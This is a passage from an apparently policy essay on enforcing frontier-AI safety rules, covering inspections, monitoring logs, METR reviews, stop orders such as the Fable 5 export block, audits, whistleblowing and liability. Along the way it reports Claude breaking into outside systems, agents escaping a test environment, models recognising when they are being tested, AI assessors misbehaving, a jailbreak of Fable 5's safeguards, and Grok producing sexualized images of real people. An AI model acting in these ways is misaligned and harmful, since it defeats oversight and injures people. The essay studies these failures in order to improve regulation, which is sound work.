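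| Evidence | What it could reveal | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, including versions in internal use | A dangerous ability that the company missed or played down | Commission can demand access, including the weights; disputed before release | No power to test models |
| Test logs | Tests that the company skipped, or failed and ran again | Commission can demand them | Published summaries; subpoena if the attorney general investigates |
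| Training records | Training that taught the model to pass the test | Commission can demand them | Subpoena if the attorney general investigates |
| Incident data | Failures that the company didn't report | Company must report serious incidents; Commission can ask for more | Company reports incidents that it thinks meet the definition |

The Commission can request test logs and evaluate models only if it knows the tests and models exist, which limits EU powers that look nearly complete on paper. Outsiders know about Model 2, an internal Anthropic model, because the company chose to describe it. Anthropic disclosed the model in August 2026 and had no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

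In California, the violations an inspector could find also depend on what the company has promised. Nathan Calvin of Encode has criticized Anthropic's compliance framework for having no binding provisions on internal use of its models. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, even a regulator with full access to Anthropic's offices would have few promises about internal use to enforce.

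Companies also produce more records than any regulator could read. About 30,000 AI agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions that month, and its automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, which works out to at least 21,000.

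Anthropic had trouble searching its own records after Claude broke into outside systems. According to its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR's investigation, and found a fourth break-in from seven months earlier. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

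The AI Office's 38 safety staff would need about two and a half years to read those 9.2 million transcripts, with each person reading one a minute. A minute is far too short, because the sessions that led to break-ins contained 10 to 34 hours of active work. A regulator therefore has to use AI to search. Using the company's own model carries some risk, since Anthropic told investors that AI systems assigned to assess other models have misbehaved, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. A regulator would do better to use a rival's model and to plant known violations in the records to see whether the search finds them.

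A regulator could also start with the cases that the company's own monitoring has flagged. Anthropic's system escalates about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, and two or three inspectors could read all of them. They could then sample at random from the cases it didn't escalate, to estimate how much it misses. This would work only where there is monitoring, and Anthropic says that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

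### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much access matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted anything, but did neither.

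Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

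Three people with one document could find weak points in Anthropic's reasoning and learn something from the unpublished examples, but they couldn't check whether its facts were true. Their reassurance also won't last, because models are becoming more capable.

METR had much more access for its second review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models and let METR interview its researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A regulator enforcing SB 53 would want this kind of finding, because the law penalizes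 companies that don't follow their own frameworks.

The public can't fully check METR's work. "We redacted a lot," wrote Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who argued that publishing the details would help other companies speed up. METR said, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the redactions included some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk. Officials can read secret material under a duty of confidentiality and act on it without publishing it, so a company has less excuse to withhold it from them.

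A company can also decline a voluntary review. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks from AI agents working inside the companies, and none had the right to approve the overall report. But xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part.

Even complete access has a limit, because models sometimes recognize that they are being tested. METR (2026) raised this as its main doubt in a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also lists it as a limitation of its August report. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognized emissions tests, and researchers exposed it by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. The closest equivalent for an AI inspector is studying records of the model's everyday use, which is another reason to want access to the logs as well as the model.

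### Do inspections prevent harm?

The best evidence on whether inspections work comes from workplace safety. California's workplace safety agency chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. The random selection matters because regulators usually inspect workplaces that have had accidents, which makes inspections look useless or even harmful in a simple comparison.

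The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than the others, and their injury costs were 26% lower. Levine and his colleagues found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or put employers out of business. Workplace safety fines in the United States are usually a few thousand dollars, so much of the effect probably came from the inspections and what employers had to fix afterwards.

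The 9.4% fall in injuries can't be used to predict how much inspections would reduce harm from frontier AI companies. Injuries are common enough to count, but AI catastrophes would be too rare for anyone to measure a similar fall. Workplace inspectors also knew from decades of experience what made a workplace safe, and could often teach a small employer something. AI companies, however, usually know more about their models than a regulator does, and researchers disagree about which safeguards work.

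But some of the failures of 2026 look more like simple safety lapses than difficult questions about AI. Anthropic's testing partner had left a supposedly isolated test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons didn't run on contractors' chats for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026. An inspector with a checklist could have tested for these problems by trying to reach a website from inside the test environment and typing a forbidden question into the contractors' version of Claude. Neither check requires highly paid staff. I expect inspections to help most with failures like these.

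A later study supports concentrating inspections where the danger is greatest. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found that random inspections by the federal workplace safety agency reduced serious injuries by about 9% over five years. They estimated that the agency could have prevented about twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had chosen its targets better.

### Inspectors who stay

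An AI company may change its models every few weeks, so occasional visits suit it less well than they suit a workshop. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally has at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, who work there every day. They can enter without notice and see how the plant runs when nobody is preparing for a visit. The commission limits their stay at one plant, usually to seven years, so that they don't become too close to its staff.

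Resident inspectors can still miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football almost through the reactor's lid. The plant's owner had put off an inspection of that area, and the regulator had agreed to the delay although it had signs of a problem.

Large banks have even more supervisors, but they help only if they are in the right place and can see the right records. In 2012 about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, nearly three times as many people as the AI Office has working on safety for the whole industry. None of the examiners worked in the London office whose traders lost the bank about $6 billion that year.

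The evidence is better on what happens when supervisors leave. In 1983 the regulator of US savings and loan associations moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of the staff quit. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) found that the institutions in that district then took more risks and were more likely to fail than similar ones elsewhere. The same laws and penalties applied to both groups, so the difference probably came from the loss of supervisors. This is the closest thing I know of to a test of staffing alone, though lending is easier to measure than AI safety.

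Placing two resident inspectors at each of five frontier AI companies would take ten people, plus specialists they could call on. The EU AI Office could afford that, but it has no right to station staff permanently in a company's San Francisco office. Only US authorities could require a company there to accept resident inspectors, and none currently does.

OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily promised to let "embedded evaluators" work inside them, and Anthropic says that its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. The companies still have considerable control over what the evaluators can investigate and publish. The evaluators can't fine anyone, and nobody has settled when they should report a violation to a regulator.

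### Making the companies pay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, and it charges more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main US regulator of national banks, also relies on fees. Supervisory fees let a regulator's budget grow with the industry, and they give a legislature that wants to reduce spending less reason to cut that budget.

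The EU already charges such a fee under the Digital Services Act. For 2023 it totaled about €45 million, divided among the largest services by their number of users. Meta and TikTok challenged how their bills were calculated, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the bills because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The ruling leaves the EU free to charge a fee, and the court kept the bills in effect for up to a year after the judgment became final so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

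The same fee would work poorly for AI because the law caps it at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. Meta complained that profitable platforms have to cover the share of unprofitable ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported large losses, so they would pay nothing for their supervision.

Revenue would be a better base for the charge, though on 2025 figures Alphabet would pay about 96% of the three companies' total. Charging every company above a certain size the same amount might be fairer, because examining a dangerous model takes about the same work whoever owns it. If 160 staff cost €250,000 each, including offices and computing, the total would be €40 million, or €4 million each for ten companies, which is less than Anthropic's hourly revenue.

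The usual objection to funding a regulator through company fees is that it becomes dependent on those companies. The clearest example is the Office of Thrift Supervision, a US agency that got more than a tenth of its income from one bank, Washington Mutual, and treated it leniently until the bank collapsed in 2008. Washington Mutual could have switched to another regulator and taken its fees with it. The danger is smaller with the EU's AI Office, because a company that wants to sell in Europe can't switch to another regulator. It would be larger among US states if companies could choose where to register.

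A fee alone also doesn't solve the pay problem, because the AI Office would need permission to pay more than the Commission's normal salaries or to spend the money on outside experts. But few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to.

### Audits

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. These should save the regulator most of the work and let auditors see material that the companies would never publish. The weakness is that companies normally choose and pay their auditors.

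An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to make auditors more independent of the companies they audit. Industrial plants there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) changed the system for a random group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

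Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic will pay directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that firms in this role shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The Gujarat results support this argument, although smoke is much easier to remeasure than a company's safety reasoning is to reassess. Illinois could use most of the Gujarat design at little cost if it collected a fee from each company and assigned the auditors itself.

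### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a violation before anyone else. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the securities regulator 7%.

The AI Office has had a whistleblower tool since November 2025. Employees and contractors can send a report in any EU language through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions without giving their names, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. Such reports can help a small regulator because an insider can tell it which log to request.

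People outside the companies have fewer options. The AI Office's general complaints tool doesn't accept complaints about the duties of model providers. Businesses that build products on another company's model can make these complaints through a separate channel, but they have to identify themselves to the AI Office, which may then question their supplier. An independent researcher who discovers that a company skipped a safety test can use neither channel, and would have to write to the AI Office informally or persuade its scientific panel to issue a warning.

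David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said publicly that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. OpenAI also fired three safety researchers that week. Robinson argued that the problem went deeper than specific rules or new laws, to the companies' culture. A regulator can't fine a company for its culture, so it would need more specific evidence from someone in his position.

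Employees who own shares in their company can also lose a lot of money by reporting it. The AI Act offers whistleblowers no reward. The US securities regulator pays them between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. In healthcare, where US law also lets whistleblowers share in the money recovered, Dyck and his colleagues found that employees had exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. A 10% reward would be €45 million on a €450 million fine, enough to rival the value of many employees' shares, but only $100,000 on SB 53's maximum penalty, which is a few weeks' pay for a senior engineer.

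### Watching a few companies closely

Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She also wants it to look for biological risks and loss of control before a visible accident happens. If the safety team assigned 30 of its 38 people to five companies, each company would have six people overseeing it, enough to read the escalated cases, check that test environments are isolated and interview a few engineers every month.

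Nobody would then be watching the other companies. A company with little revenue can still release a dangerous model, and if it publishes the weights, it can't take them back. Random checks on these companies would help, since none of them could be sure of avoiding one. The AI Office could also share the work with the UK institute, which has more technical staff but no power to make a company answer. Confidentiality rules make it hard for the two to exchange company secrets, but they could agree on which tests to run, so that a company couldn't give each of them a model that behaves differently.

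## Do stop orders, lawsuits and personal liability work better than fines?

Stop orders have made AI companies act within days, while fines have taken years and often failed on appeal. But most of the resulting changes were modest, and a mistaken order hurts customers immediately. Private lawsuits have cost Anthropic more than any regulator has, mainly because authors don't have to prove their losses under copyright law. Evidence from banking suggests that personal liability makes executives more careful, but AI laws rarely use it.

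### How the US government stopped Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for defensive security work. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from both versions, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both versions for everyone. Both were disabled by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

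The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model, while Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws. Anthropic added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5.

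The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests for danger. It blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The company also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, which may do more for safety than the classifier, though the promise is voluntary.

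Neither side has published the cost of the shutdown. The new models had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic kept selling its older ones. At the earlier estimate of $340 million for a month's delay, 19 days would cost about $215 million. The true figure was probably lower because Anthropic's sales in June were well below October's. Even half of $215 million would be close to $138 million, the maximum fine the AI Act allows on Anthropic's 2025 turnover.

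The timing probably put more pressure on Anthropic than the lost sales did. The company was preparing to go public, and Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* pointed out that this is hard with a key product off the market. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its revenue forecast unchanged but lowered its estimate of the chance of a listing by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic later listed in November.

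### Was the order lawful?

Bloomberg published the letter, an "is informed" notice, on 16 June. Such notices let the Commerce Department tell a company privately, with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. The department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

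Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for the letter's restrictions uncertain. The restrictions applied to foreigners from all countries, but the letter cited a regulation on military intelligence in only a few, such as Russia and China. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

It is harder to say whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The rules cover the release of technology or source code, and they treat a release to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A Fable 5 customer gets answers from the model, but its weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

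The government's best reply is probably that access can gradually give the technology away, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the answers. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer which helps someone carry out a cyberattack may itself be controlled technology. That would be a better justification for blocking those answers than for blocking every foreign user. He notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised the same question, but the department lifted the restrictions a week later.

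Critics also objected to the procedure. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. More than 100 cybersecurity experts called for a reversal, according to Stan's *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found no clear reason for the government to single out Anthropic. A senior official, however, blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

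Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the government had assessed the risk itself. The lack of outside review helps explain how the department could act three days after the launch. It also means nobody outside the department had to check whether Amazon's finding was serious enough.

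### Blocks on ChatGPT and Grok

Regulators in Europe and Asia have also stopped AI products or the use of data to train them.

| Case | Demand | Time to compliance | How lasting the change was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, United States, June 2026 | No access for foreign nationals without a licence | Under 7 hours to disable the models; 18 days until the government lifted the restrictions | New classifier; voluntary promises on future models |
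| ChatGPT, Italy, March 2023 | Stop using Italians' data, then add privacy notices, a way to object and age checks | About a day to withdraw; 28 days to return with changes | The changes came long before the fine, which a court later annulled |
| Grok's training data, Ireland, August 2024 | Stop training on EU users' public posts | About 2 days to suspend; 4 weeks to make it permanent | Permanent for the data covered; new investigation in April 2025 |
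| Grok's images, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, January 2026 | Stop producing sexualized images of real people | 4 days from the first block to new limits | Reporters could still produce such images in late January |

Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data 11 days after a leak exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI itself then withdrew the service, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported. On 12 April the regulator published its conditions for lifting the order, listed in Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI met the 30 April deadline two days early. It added information about training data, a form for objecting to the use of personal data and an age check at sign-up, according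 to Chan's *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (2023).

OpenAI could make most of these changes with a web page or a form. The regulator had also demanded a public information campaign by mid-May 2023, and in December 2024 it was still ordering OpenAI to run one.

That second order came with the €15 million fine, which the regulator decided on 19 months after the block. A Rome court annulled the fine over jurisdiction, not because OpenAI had obeyed the law. According to *Establish, Then Escape?*, the court thought Italy had lost its authority over the case when OpenAI set up an Irish office, although the conduct came before the office existed. *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that Ireland can punish that earlier conduct either. If it can't, a company could escape pending fines by opening an office in the right country. Italy's block, by contrast, had most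 of its effect before OpenAI opened its Irish office.

Ireland's privacy regulator went to court in August 2024 to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X suspended the training within days and committed in September to making the suspension permanent. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) says no lead privacy regulator had used such powers over AI before. Because X settled, the judge never decided whether the training was lawful. The commitment covered posts collected between May and August 2024, and the regulator opened an investigation into X's wider use of Europeans' posts in April 2025.

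In January 2026, Grok users were making sexualized images of real women and, in some cases, children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia did so the next day and the Philippines followed within a week. On 14 January, X said Grok would stop editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. British, European and Californian officials were also pressing X that week, so the change can't be credited to the three blocks alone. The three countries restored access between 21 January and 1 February, after promises from the company. But even with the new limits, Grok produced sexualized images when Reuters reporters tested it in mid-January and again on 27 and 28 January, although they told it the people shown had not consented.

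### Why orders work faster than fines

A company that appeals a fine can often keep its money and continue the disputed conduct until the appeal is decided. A stop order makes the company lose sales every day it is in force, so delay hurts the company instead of the regulator. The company can end those losses by fixing the problem, but a fix doesn't cancel a fine for past conduct.

An urgent order usually requires less proof than a fine. Italy's regulator needed only enough evidence to justify a temporary halt, and could investigate the rest later. It also didn't have to calculate a fine, one of the steps that went wrong in Luxembourg's case against Amazon.

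A company that disobeys an order may face severe penalties. Under US export law, a person who wilfully violates the controls can go to prison for up to 20 years. The government could have argued that every answer Fable 5 gave to a foreign user was a separate violation. Anthropic's executives thought the order was wrong, but they would have risked prison by ignoring it.

Hosted AI models are also unusually easy to withdraw. A carmaker may need months to recall vehicles, but Anthropic could disable Fable 5 from its own offices. If people have already downloaded a model's weights, though, the developer cannot disable their copies, even if ordered to.

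### When a stop order fails

A mistaken order harms people who have done nothing wrong. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ChatGPT block, then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time, so the harm seems to have been brief partly because many people bypassed the block.

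Businesses that have built a model into their own products can't always switch so easily. Greenberg Traurig warned that customers who moved from Fable 5 to another model might first have to check the new one against their contracts, privacy rules and testing procedures. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, this disruption had little benefit. Security teams also lost a tool for finding flaws before criminals did.

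Courts can suspend an order, as Ireland's High Court did with the one against TikTok. This is more likely if the order is vague or the regulator has skipped a step, as often happens when officials hurry. But a suspension takes time to obtain, and an AI company may prefer to negotiate. Anthropic negotiated in June, and its model was available again in less than three weeks.

Some companies will leave a market rather than comply. Italy has banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek since early 2025, and Cross-Border Data Forum describes the company as effectively excluded from the market. Italians can still download DeepSeek's published weights, so the ban does more to protect their data than to protect people from the model's capabilities.

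A ban on sales also does not cover models that a company uses only internally. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing, and the AI Act's power to withdraw a model from the market has the same weakness. The Commerce Department's letter did affect work inside Anthropic, because it covered foreign employees, but the American staff could continue. Rozenshtein points out that excluding foreign researchers might keep out some of the people needed to fix the problem. To stop dangerous internal work, a regulator would need the power to halt training or testing, and access to computing records to check whether the company had obeyed.

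### Severe sanctions make mild ones work

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators need a range of sanctions, which they drew as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the bottom, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties and suspension of a licence, with permanent loss of the licence at the top. A regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company resists and moves back down when it cooperates. Most cases should end near the bottom, because both sides know that continued resistance will bring harsher sanctions.

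A defiant company has little to fear from a regulator that has only mild sanctions. But a regulator whose only sanction is very severe will rarely dare to use it, and companies will notice. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator can safely be gentle when it has harsher sanctions in reserve.

The events of June 2026 fit this argument fairly well. By Sacks's account, Anthropic refused a request and then obeyed an order within hours. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, and that OpenAI did so while objecting to the practice. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal".

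But the government had no option between a request and a worldwide shutdown. If the law had allowed it, the government could have ordered Anthropic to fix the safeguard within ten days, or to disable only Fable 5's security functions. The EU has a wider range of enforcement powers, with information requests, fines and withdrawal orders, though it has no daily penalties for models. The state laws have a $1 million penalty and very few stronger sanctions.

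Starting gently is a poor idea if the first violation could be a catastrophe. Ayres and Braithwaite's approach depends on repeated dealings, in which a regulator can learn whether a company is making honest mistakes or testing the regulator's limits. If a company releases the weights of a dangerous model, the regulator cannot undo the release. For duties where a single violation could do such harm, a regulator should probably begin with a temporary halt.

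The harshest sanction also works as a threat only if the company believes a government would use it. Fable 5 was three days old, and customers could return to Anthropic's previous model. If hospitals and banks depended on Claude, a government would hesitate to disable every Claude model, and Anthropic would know that. An order against only the newest model avoids much of this problem, especially if the government issues it before customers have built anything on that model.

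### Should frontier AI companies need a licence?

Under a licensing system, a company would have to satisfy a regulator before it released a model, or perhaps before it trained one. If the evidence was poor, the regulator could refuse the license. It wouldn't have to discover a violation, win a case and survive an appeal while the product stayed on sale.

The best-known success is in medicine. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, an examiner at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide because the manufacturer's safety data were inadequate. She didn't have to prove that the drug was dangerous. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, most of them in countries where it had been on sale.

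The same agency also illustrates the drawback of requiring approval. Congress tightened the drug approval rules in 1962, and the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, with no clear improvement in their quality. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. But a regulator has a lasting reason to be too cautious, because the public blames it for harmful products it approved and seldom hears about useful ones it delayed.

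Licensing would be harder for AI because there is no agreed test for whether a model is safe. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to finish a standard drug review in ten months, and a frontier model might be out of date by then. Large companies could handle the paperwork more easily than new competitors, and the AI Office's 38 safety staff could not review every release in depth. Approving models without examining them properly might do harm, because companies would then cite the approval in their defence.

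Licensing the company may be more practical than licensing each model. Banks, for example, need permission to operate and must accept inspections, but they don't need approval for each loan. An AI company's licence could require secure test environments and outside access to internal models, which a ban on sales doesn't cover. The regulator could restrict the licence if the company broke those conditions, and examine individual models only when they passed some threshold of danger.

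Days before the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The president's executive order of June 2026 is much weaker. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and they can decline. The export-control power works somewhat like a licence without published standards. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar restrictions could come again, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

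### Why authors won $1.5 billion

Anthropic's largest known legal bill came from a private lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was lawful, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that summer to pay $1.5 billion for about 480,000 works, or roughly $3,000 each. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025, with payment due in four instalments over two years, one of them only after final approval.

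The settlement equals about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and nearly 11 times the maximum AI Act fine on that revenue. The authors who sued had an unusual advantage, because US copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, even if the owner can't show any loss. At the maximum, Anthropic would have owed $72 billion for 480,000 works. The company's own records showed what it had downloaded, so it had good reason to settle before a trial.

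Even so, the settlement did little to change how Anthropic trains its models. The company had to destroy the pirated files but not the models, and it can keep training on books it buys.

### Proving that a model caused the harm

People who sue over injuries have a much harder task, because they usually have to show that the company was careless or its product defective, and that they would not have been hurt otherwise.

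In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself following months of conversations with ChatGPT. They said the chatbot had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI answered that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury in such a case can read every conversation but still has to decide what a troubled teenager would have done without the chatbot. Seven more suits over suicides and delusions followed against OpenAI in November 2025.

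The suits may already have had some effect. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued, although state attorneys general were also pressing it. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, agreed to settle several families' claims. The settlements compensated the families but left open how much proof of causation a court would require.

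Causation would be even harder to prove after a cyberattack or a biological attack. The victims might never learn which model the attacker used. If they did, the company could argue that the attacker would have succeeded with another model. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5 in June, when it showed that weaker models could produce the same exploit. The argument didn't prevent an order in that dispute, but it might defeat a claim for damages.

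One group of plaintiffs is trying to avoid the problem by asking for a court order instead of damages. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, which the state also uses in its suit against OpenAI, and cite warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

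Private plaintiffs can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court made this easier for nonprofits in 2023, when it ruled that staff time spent responding to an unfair practice can count as such a loss. The nonprofits will probably have more trouble winning a halt to frontier development, which would affect a whole industry. Two federal judges recently refused even to break up parts of Google. A narrower order, such as a ban on testing hacking agents in insecure environments, seems much more likely to succeed.

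### Insurance and punitive damages

Insurance could make damages more effective. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. But to set a price, it needs to know roughly how often accidents happen and how much they cost. CBS News noted that insurers have never had to write policies for AI risks like Anthropic's.

Many insurers have started to exclude AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that remove generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. A small company that builds a product on Claude may therefore have no insurance if the product injures someone, which gives the victim more reason to sue Anthropic. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources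 put the figure much lower.

Some disasters could be too large for any company to pay for, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should respond by awarding punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. The company would then pay in advance for the risk of a catastrophe. Weil would also hold companies liable for some kinds of harm even if they had been careful, and require them to carry insurance.

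Suppose a company's decision creates a one in 100,000 chance of a disaster with $10 trillion in losses that nobody could collect, which is an expected loss of $100 million. The decision also creates a one in 20 chance of a similar but smaller accident that costs its victims $10 million. If the smaller accident happened, the company would pay the $10 million plus $2 billion in punitive damages. A one in 20 chance of paying $2 billion has an expected cost of $100 million, which equals the expected loss from the disaster.

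This would give a company a reason to reduce the risk before a catastrophe, while it still had the money to pay. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and the two sides' experts could give estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in the example they are 200 times the compensation. Courts can consider the harm that might have happened, which supports Weil's argument, but lawmakers would probably have to change state law first.

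The proposal also works only if there are smaller accidents to punish. The Hugging Face attack is close to the kind of accident Weil has in mind, since it did limited damage but showed that agents could escape and attack a real company. But a model might help someone design a new virus without any smaller accident happening first.

### Making executives pay

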